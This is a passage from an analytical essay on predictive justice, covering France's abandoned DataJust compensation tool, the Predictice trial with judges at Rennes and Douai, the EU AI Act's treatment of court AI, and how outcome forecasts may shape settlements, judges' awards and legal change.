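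The firms in these accounts are repeat players themselves. According to a digital risk company's analysis cited by PYMNTS, 56 firms that pursue transport companies spent more than $228 million a year on search advertising, or about $4 million each. Snape's sources also say that plaintiffs' lawyers share tactics across firms, although Engstrom and Engstrom had expected small injury practices to struggle to act together. The contest Galanter described between insurer and victim is therefore partly one between two repeat players, the insurer and the victim's law firm. The client still has only one case and, as in Mexico City, may not hear what her lawyer knows.

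### DataJust, a free forecast that failed

The French government tried to give victims the figures directly. In March 2017, its justice ministry had published a plan to reform civil liability, partly to make compensation for similar injuries more consistent. *DataJust* (2022), a presentation by the department in charge, the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, describes the planned tool as an official, reliable and free compensation guide for victims, insurers, lawyers and judges.

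Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020) authorised the ministry to spend two years developing the algorithm. The parties would use the guide to estimate a fair settlement, judges would consult it for information, and the government would use the data to evaluate its policies. According to the law firm Soulier Avocats, the development team said that victims could compare an insurer's offer with what a court might award. Predictice makes the same argument for its own service, but victims would not need a subscription to use the guide.

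Many victims' advocates opposed it. Haddad-Mimoun identifies two fears, that compensation would become standardised and that the standard amount would act as a ceiling. French law entitles victims to full compensation for their own losses, whatever other people received. Petitprez and Bigot (2020), in *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l'évaluation du dommage corporel ?*, argue that an average taken from old judgments could stop compensation from developing. Their example is a severely disabled person's lost chance of having a family. Courts once treated this as part of other losses but began to compensate it separately as attitudes changed. A table built from the earlier judgments would not have listed it as a separate loss.

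The ministry's reply, published by the Assemblée nationale, was that it was only studying whether an indicative guide was possible for non-financial harm such as suffering. Unofficial guides already existed, as Haddad-Mimoun points out, so abandoning DataJust would not make every award individual. The National Bar Council's representative said in a statement reported by the French news site ActuIA that the Council was "not opposed in principle".

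Other objections concerned privacy. The algorithm needed details of victims' injuries, and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the decree. The group's *Mémoire en réplique* (2021), its final written argument, objected that the courts had kept names in their internal databases so that judges could look up individual cases, and that mass processing was a different purpose. It also quoted the ministry as saying that development would show which personal data were useful. The group took this as an admission that the ministry was processing data it might not need. The Conseil d'État rejected the challenges to the decree on 30 December 2021.

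ActuIA reports that the ministry nonetheless abandoned the project two weeks later, on 13 January 2022. The June 2022 presentation gives technical reasons. Six lawyers had annotated appeal decisions from 2017 to 2019 to train software to find the type of injury and the sums claimed, offered and awarded. But some judgments didn't give the victim's date of birth or the severity of the injury, and others compensated losses that the standard French list of injury damages doesn't include.

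The sums could also mislead. If four victims have identical injuries worth €100,000 each and one was 40% to blame, the court awards that victim €60,000. A program that averages the awards will value the injury at €90,000. The team entered the full amount by hand in some of these cases, which took time. It concluded that there were too many details to extract and too few decisions to learn from, and that it could not guarantee reliable results.

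That was a good reason to stop. An official guide that was 10% too low would have done more harm than a private one, because every insurer could have cited it to every victim. But stopping also left the commercial tools to those who could pay for them, and these tools work from similar judgments and face many of the same difficulties. Haddad-Mimoun says that Predictice reads documents with 96% reliability, but that figure doesn't show whether the resulting averages are right. In a written parliamentary question, *Justice prédictive DataJust* (Hetzel, 2022), the deputy Patrick Hetzel asked what had happened to the project, how much it had cost and whether the ministry planned to keep the data. The question lapsed when his term ended in June 2022.

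DataJust therefore never tested whether free figures help victims. The best evidence that they can help comes from the trials in Mexico City, where researchers explained a forecast to workers in person.

### Choosing a lawyer, writing a brief and watching the courts

A person with one case might benefit more from knowing which lawyer to hire than from a forecast of the result. Mojon and colleagues, whose work from 2025 Lera and colleagues cite, ranked American law firms by treating each lawsuit as a game between the firms on the two sides. In the simplest ranking of this kind, each firm has a strength, and a firm of strength a beats one of strength b with probability

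a / (a + b)

so a firm of strength 3 should beat a firm of strength 1 in 75% of cases. Beating a strong opponent then counts for more than beating a weak one, which a plain win rate ignores. Mojon and colleagues found that rankings by reputation matched firms' results poorly. A client should still be careful with the new ranking, because a firm can climb it by accepting only strong cases, and a person with a difficult claim may need a firm that is willing to take it.

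Tippett, Alexander and their colleagues found that citations to precedent best predict a ruling. They saw this as a problem for poorer litigants, because good legal research is expensive. They proposed a free tool that would suggest relevant precedents, which could help someone whose lawyer had missed an important case.

Many litigants already ask a chatbot about their case. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers said that these clients come away with unrealistic expectations and irrelevant case law, and that this makes cases harder to settle. Lawyers have a motive to say so, since these clients question their advice more often. Some clients may be right to refuse a settlement that their lawyer recommends. But a chatbot that is given only one side's story, and has no record of how its earlier estimates turned out, could easily encourage the overconfidence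 that a tested forecast is supposed to correct.

People who never consult a forecast can still benefit if someone uses court statistics on their behalf. In the study of 30 Australian judges, the gap in success rates between refugee applicants with and without lawyers was much wider before some judges than before others. A legal aid organisation with only a few lawyers could use such figures to decide which hearings to send them to. It would first need to find out how much of the gap the lawyers caused, because applicants without lawyers may have had weaker cases.

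## The line between assessing risk and deciding cases

A company can set aside €18,000 for a dismissed employee's claim because such claims succeed 60% of the time and bring €30,000 when they do, but a court can't award her €18,000 on the same grounds. Suppose 100 employees bring claims like hers, and the law entitles 60 of them to €30,000 each and the other 40 to nothing. The company's reserves would add up to the €1.8 million it has to pay. But if a court awarded everyone €18,000, it would get all 100 cases wrong, giving 60 people €12,000 too little and 40 people €18,000 too much.

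The best argument that predictive justice evaluates risk and doesn't adjudicate is that a frequency describes what courts did in a group of cases, not what one person owes another. An insurer deals with the whole group, so its errors on individual claims can cancel out. A court has to decide the individual case and give reasons that the loser can dispute before a higher court. If it ruled for a dismissed employee only because six in ten similar employees won, the employer would have nothing to dispute, because that reason isn't about this dismissal.

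Even a tool that named the winner correctly 99 times in 100 would still be forecasting what judges decide after examining the evidence and applying the law. If judges relied on the tool to decide cases, there would be no independent decisions left to test it against, and nobody could spot its mistakes.

The argument is weaker for sums of money than for liability. The law has criteria for whether a dismissal was unfair, but it has no formula for compensating the grief of someone who has lost a child. A judge has little to go on except what other courts have awarded, and treating like cases alike is itself a legal reason to consider those awards. Past awards can therefore form part of the reasoning, but an average is at most a starting point, because the judge must still explain why those cases resemble this one.

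### The trial at Rennes and Douai

In 2017, volunteer judges at the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested Predictice on civil cases, with the justice ministry's support. The company had won a hackathon prize the previous December for an application that calculated divorce payments and dismissal compensation, and it used the money to develop the product. The press called the trial a failure. For *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019) interviewed four judges at one of the two courts, about half of those who took part there. The paper leaves the court unnamed and gives the company a pseudonym.

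The launch meeting went badly. One judge greeted the company's representative with "the nightmare has arrived". The court's computers were so old that many judges saw only a degraded version of the interface, and some visitors from other courts couldn't connect to the wifi. The representative was used to businesses whose staff enjoy testing new software together, but the judges each worked alone, as they do on their cases. Some ran test searches, and one looked up questions from cases she was handling.

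All four judges tried the software a few times and lost interest. It returned too many irrelevant results, and they couldn't search properly by their own criteria. They also had less need of it because French judges had been making such tools for years. In the court's employment division, a judge had built a spreadsheet that gave compensation for unfair dismissal by age and length of service, and colleagues had revised it to keep their awards reasonably consistent. For bodily injuries, judges from several courts had written an indicative guide, which the national school for judges now teaches.

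The judges wanted both consistent awards and independence, and they spoke several times of the "lazy judge" who would copy the figure. These aims had already conflicted over who should see the judges' own tools. Some judges refused to share the dismissal spreadsheet with lawyers because it would look as if the court had made up its mind in advance. Around 2008 to 2010, some court presidents opposed circulating the injury guide because they feared that people would criticise judges who departed from it. The supporters of publication won by arguing that parties who knew what to expect could settle without going to court.

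All four judges likewise thought Predictice could help lawyers make realistic demands and settle routine cases. One added that insurers' first offers tended to be lower than court awards in similar cases, so victims who knew the award figures could turn those offers down.

The trial's failure supports the argument less than it seems to. The judges gave up the software because it searched poorly, not because they thought averages had no place in their work, and they went on using averages of their own. Four interviews about a product from 2017 can't show what judges would do with software that worked well.

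### Systems that courts run themselves

Cyrus Tata, who studies sentencing, distinguishes systems that inform a judge's discretion from systems that govern it. In the 1990s, courts in Canada and Scotland introduced sentencing information systems that, according to their supporters, only informed it. A judge could look up the sentences in similar cases but still made the decision. Licoppe and Dumoulin contrast the Scottish system, which judges helped to build, with the French pilot, in which a private company supplied a product aimed at lawyers and businesses.

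Having a system in the courthouse doesn't mean that judges rely on it. Licoppe and Dumoulin cite the sociologist Angèle Christin, who studied American courts with software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. People there didn't use the scores systematically, and when they did, it wasn't necessarily at the moment of decision. These scores forecast a defendant's behaviour, but the same caution applies to software that forecasts a court's ruling.

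The Cour de cassation is unusual among French courts in having its own data science team. In a report on its use of AI, the Cour de cassation (2025) describes software developed from 2019 to remove names from judgments, and a tool introduced in 2020 that helps send each appeal to the right civil chamber. The court says the routing tool has considerably improved how it organises its work. The team has also worked on finding conflicting decisions, and the court reports what it calls interesting results in matching similar judgments and summarising them.

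Searching for conflicts between judgments uses statistics to inform a court without deciding anything. Suppose appeal courts interpret a statute one way in 70% of their judgments and another in 30%. The Cour de cassation can see from this split that it has a question to settle, but not which interpretation is correct, and the minority may well be right.

A working group asked all the court's judges what they wanted from AI and identified no need for help with the decision itself. It attributed this partly to the judges' specialisation. It also thought such help would raise major ethical and legal problems in a court that has the last word on what the law means. It saw strong potential in drafting aids, for instance in long series of near-identical disputes, but considered them more delicate the closer they come to affecting the result. The finding may not extend to the lower courts, where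 a judge who assesses damages for injuries every week might answer differently.

The justice ministry has gone further in rejecting predictive justice. In the foreword to its *L'IA au service de la justice*, also from 2025, Haffide Boulakras, deputy director of the school for judges, sets the subject aside as a hackneyed question. He writes that private companies have taken it up, but he sees no point in the ministry doing so for now, except to demonstrate its limits and fight any harmful effects. This is a marked change for a ministry that backed the 2017 trial and then tried to build DataJust.

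The ministry's other plans make the change less complete than it sounds. Boulakras and his colleagues recommend an AI assistant for all judges and staff, licences for commercial AI research tools and, from 2026, modules that help to draft decisions. If a research tool processes a file and retrieves ten similar judgments, eight of them for the employee, it gives the judge a win rate even if it isn't called predictive justice.

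### What European law covers

In December 2018, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter for AI in courts. Its five principles are respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and human control over decisions. The Cour de cassation still uses the charter as a reference, and interprets human control to mean that people stay involved at every stage, from analysing the file to writing the decision, and that judges use AI only to help with particular tasks. The charter is guidance, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it.

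The EU's AI Act, which is binding, lists as "high-risk" those systems meant for use by a court, or on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a concrete case. The listing also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation and arbitration. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, gives the risks of bias, error and opacity as the reason. High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers must meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight, among others.

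The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on the purpose for which the provider offers the system. A provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to approve the output, and the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with that category. This matters for predictive justice because sellers often answer concerns about robot judges by pointing out that a human still decides.

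The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where the boundary would fall inside a court. The table adds two users from outside the court.

| User and tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Judge: suggests text for a ruling from the outcomes of similar cases | Yes |
| Judge: selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Yes |
| Judge: searches a database by keyword or area of law | No |
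| Court: sorts incoming claims by type | No, unless it also makes recommendations on admissibility |
| Lawyer: forecasts the result for a client | No |
| Liability insurer: estimates what a claim will cost | No |

Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that lawyers are left out because they don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. Insurers appear elsewhere in the Act's list, but only for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. That doesn't cover a motor insurer valuing an injury claim, and regulators can't extend the list by analogy because it is exhaustive.

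The Act therefore classifies a program by its user and purpose, whatever calculation it performs. If a company offers courts a program that reads the facts of a dismissal, finds similar cases and suggests a result, the program is high-risk. This entry doesn't apply if the company offers the same program to employers' lawyers. The distinction fits the argument that an offer and a ruling need different justifications, but it leaves a gap, since a judge might privately consult a product whose provider markets it only to lawyers.

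Providers can also claim exemptions, such as those for narrow procedural tasks and for work that only prepares an assessment. In April 2025, the Cour de cassation found these exemptions so broad that most uses planned for the courts would probably escape the high-risk category. Under the Commission's later, stricter draft, software that used earlier outcomes to suggest rulings in repetitive cases would be high-risk. The court had found a similar drafting aid attractive. Another exemption, for detecting patterns in past decisions, might cover a tool that lets judges compare their own awards with the average. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and comparing individual judges may count as profiling.

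None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing them in August 2026 but postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Parliament approved the amendments in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new date for this entry is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

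### Results without a judge

Rules for judges protect people only in disputes that reach a judge, and many disputes never do. If both sides believe a forecast, it can determine what the employee receives as firmly as a ruling would, as it does in Gans's model. On this view, keeping forecasts out of judgments makes little difference.

A defender of the line can answer that a settlement binds the parties because they agreed to it. They could have agreed based on a lawyer's guess, as people did before anyone sold statistics. The forecast doesn't establish that the employer owes €18,000, and an employee who thinks her case is stronger than average can refuse the offer and ask for a judgment.

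The strength of this answer depends on the size of the claim. Suppose a customer has a 60% chance of winning €40,000, and taking the case to judgment would cost her €3,000 whatever the result. Going to court would gain her €21,000 on average, so she can credibly refuse a poor offer. If the claim is for €4,000, her expected award is €2,400, and going to court would lose her €600 on average. She can still refuse, but the other side knows that she probably won't sue, so the figure its software produces is likely to be final. A similar problem arises when a legal-expenses insurer refuses to fund a claim because its forecast chance of success is below 50%.

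The objection therefore holds for small claims. A forecast still isn't adjudication, but that distinction is of little use to someone who can't afford adjudication. She needs a cheap and quick way to reach a judge, which stricter rules on judges' software would not give her.

Licoppe and Dumoulin see a broader change in which judges, lawyers, insurers and company legal departments can now work from the same figures. This gives them a common language and makes it easier to agree. The researchers connect this change with a remark by Isabelle Sayn, who studies compensation scales, that judging is losing its special place among the ways of reaching decisions.

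Some supporters of the tools expect more settlement to remove routine disputes from the courts, leaving rarer and more complex cases in which averages are of little help and judges have more freedom. Licoppe and Dumoulin are wary because reformers made the same promise for faster criminal procedures, which instead put more pressure on prosecutors and judges to process cases. The caseload may not fall either. The Ministère de la Justice cites a Senate report that expects AI to bring more lawsuits by making it easier for lawyers to prepare documents and start proceedings.

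### When judges follow the average

The magistrate Antoine Garapon warns of a performative effect, in which a published forecast helps bring about the result it describes. Even if no rule requires it, a judge who sees that colleagues award €30,000 may find it easier to award the same amount than to explain a different one.

Suppose three judges would award €20,000, €30,000 and €40,000 for the same injury. They see the average and each moves halfway towards it, to €25,000, €30,000 and €35,000. If they do this again, the awards become €27,500, €30,000 and €32,500. The average error of a tool that always forecasts €30,000 falls from about €6,700 to about €1,700. The tool appears four times as accurate, but only because the awards moved closer to its forecast. The record of awards also shows less of the judges' original disagreement.

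There is some evidence that judges feel pressure to follow the figures. At the launch meeting in 2017, several used Predictice to compare their own decisions with the average. One reminded a colleague, whose awards turned out to be below average, that she had said they were. All four judges whom Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed brought up such comparisons, noting that they make judges answerable to one another and to outsiders. One thought that first-instance judges, who handle many kinds of dispute, might find the figures harder to resist than specialised appeal judges would. In the United States, Stiglitz reports, Chief Justice Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithmic prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

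Judges can be interested in an average without following it, however, and those in the trial soon stopped using the software. Some movement towards the average may also be an improvement. When the result depends heavily on which judge hears the case, as it seems to for refugee applicants in Australia, a judge who learns that her decisions are far from her colleagues' has a good reason to review how she decides. That is why French judges made their own scales. Judges control these scales and can correct them when they are wrong or out of date, but they can't correct a company's selection of cases.

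The usual safeguard is the duty to give reasons. An award that rests only on an average should fail on appeal, because the judge hasn't explained what this victim lost. But Licoppe and Dumoulin recall a school of legal theory that sees the reasons in a judgment as a justification written to persuade, not a record of how the judge reached the result. If that is right, a judge could adopt a statistical figure and then write good reasons for it, and a higher court could not tell. The duty to give reasons is therefore much weaker against a judge who defers to statistics without saying so.

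To measure the performative effect, researchers could give the same case file to a large group of judges, show a random half the average award, and compare the spread of awards in the two halves. If they showed some judges a deliberately wrong average, they could also distinguish judges who use the figure as a check from those who copy it. Until someone has done this, the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

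### Claims that a forecast would stop

Stiglitz accepts that forecasts of court rulings help people obey the law and lead them to bring fewer hopeless claims. But he worries that courts need some apparently hopeless claims to change the law. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, although it had accepted "separate but equal" facilities since 1896. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case against segregation, doubted that a majority of the justices was ready to overturn the old rule. Stiglitz thinks that a model trained on earlier decisions would probably have forecast a defeat.

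Marshall and his colleagues went ahead despite their doubts, so the example also shows that a discouraging forecast doesn't stop every such case. Stiglitz concludes that heavy reliance on forecasts would slow legal change without ending it. He expects most of the loss to come from unpublicized cases in which a court distinguishes an old precedent because the facts differ slightly. Courts probably adapt the law mainly through such small steps, and few people would notice if there were fewer.

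Fewer lawsuits would also mean fewer reasoned judgments. Stiglitz cites research by Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler, who found that American state courts were deciding fewer disputes over electronic consumer contracts, which hindered the development of the law in that area. Their research isn't about forecasting, but it shows that law can stop developing when cases go elsewhere. Forecasts would eventually get worse too, because they depend on new judgments. Stiglitz imagines them becoming so poor that people misjudge their chances and go back to court, which produces new judgments. He sees no guarantee that this balance would be healthy.

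One reply is that the people who change the law often care about more than one case. Suppose a tool estimates that a worker has a 3% chance of overturning a rule that denies her €30,000. Her claim is worth €900 on average, so she should drop it if it costs €15,000 to bring. For a union with 1,000 members in the same position, a victory would be worth €30 million, so a 3% chance is worth €900,000. The union should sue, and it could use the tool to choose the member with the best facts.

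Some of the important cases still reach court this way, but it changes who brings them. An organisation with many members, or a company with many similar cases, can afford to lose 32 times for one victory, but a person with an unusual grievance and nobody to share the cost can't. Her claim might have raised a question that no organisation had thought of. The reply also holds only if lawyers treat a 3% chance as a reason to consider what a victory would be worth. A firm that automatically rejects every claim below some threshold will never consider it.

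Stiglitz argues that courts aren't helpless, because forecasts depend on data that courts control. He considers several measures, from mild to drastic:

- Courts can name the judges for a case earlier or later. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., names them early because it hoped that some parties would settle to avoid certain judges.
- They can publish more opinions without an author's name, so that a model learns less about each judge.
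- They can stop publishing dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's Conseil d'État already publish none.

Courts could also make forecasting easier, for instance by offering their case records free in machine-readable form. Stiglitz thinks the best level of predictability lies between none and complete, and that courts should adjust how much data they release accordingly. He warns that the more drastic measures could change the decisions themselves, since judges who can't dissent in public may bargain differently in private. He also rules out issuing decisions without reasons, which would make forecasting harder but would remove what makes a ruling legitimate.

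All three measures are limited because they control only information about judges. Unsigned opinions and unpublished dissents could make the Supreme Court harder to forecast, since forecasting its decisions largely means forecasting nine people's votes. Changing when judges are named would make no difference there, because litigants already know which justices will sit. In the ordinary civil cases that Lera and colleagues studied, judges' records added little to a forecast that already used the rest of the file, so hiding the judges' names would barely weaken it. Hiding the names would also hurt first-time litigants more than repeat players, as the French ban on profiling judges does. The average award by salary and length of service, which is the figure most likely to settle an employee's claim, would remain available as long as courts publish their judgments.
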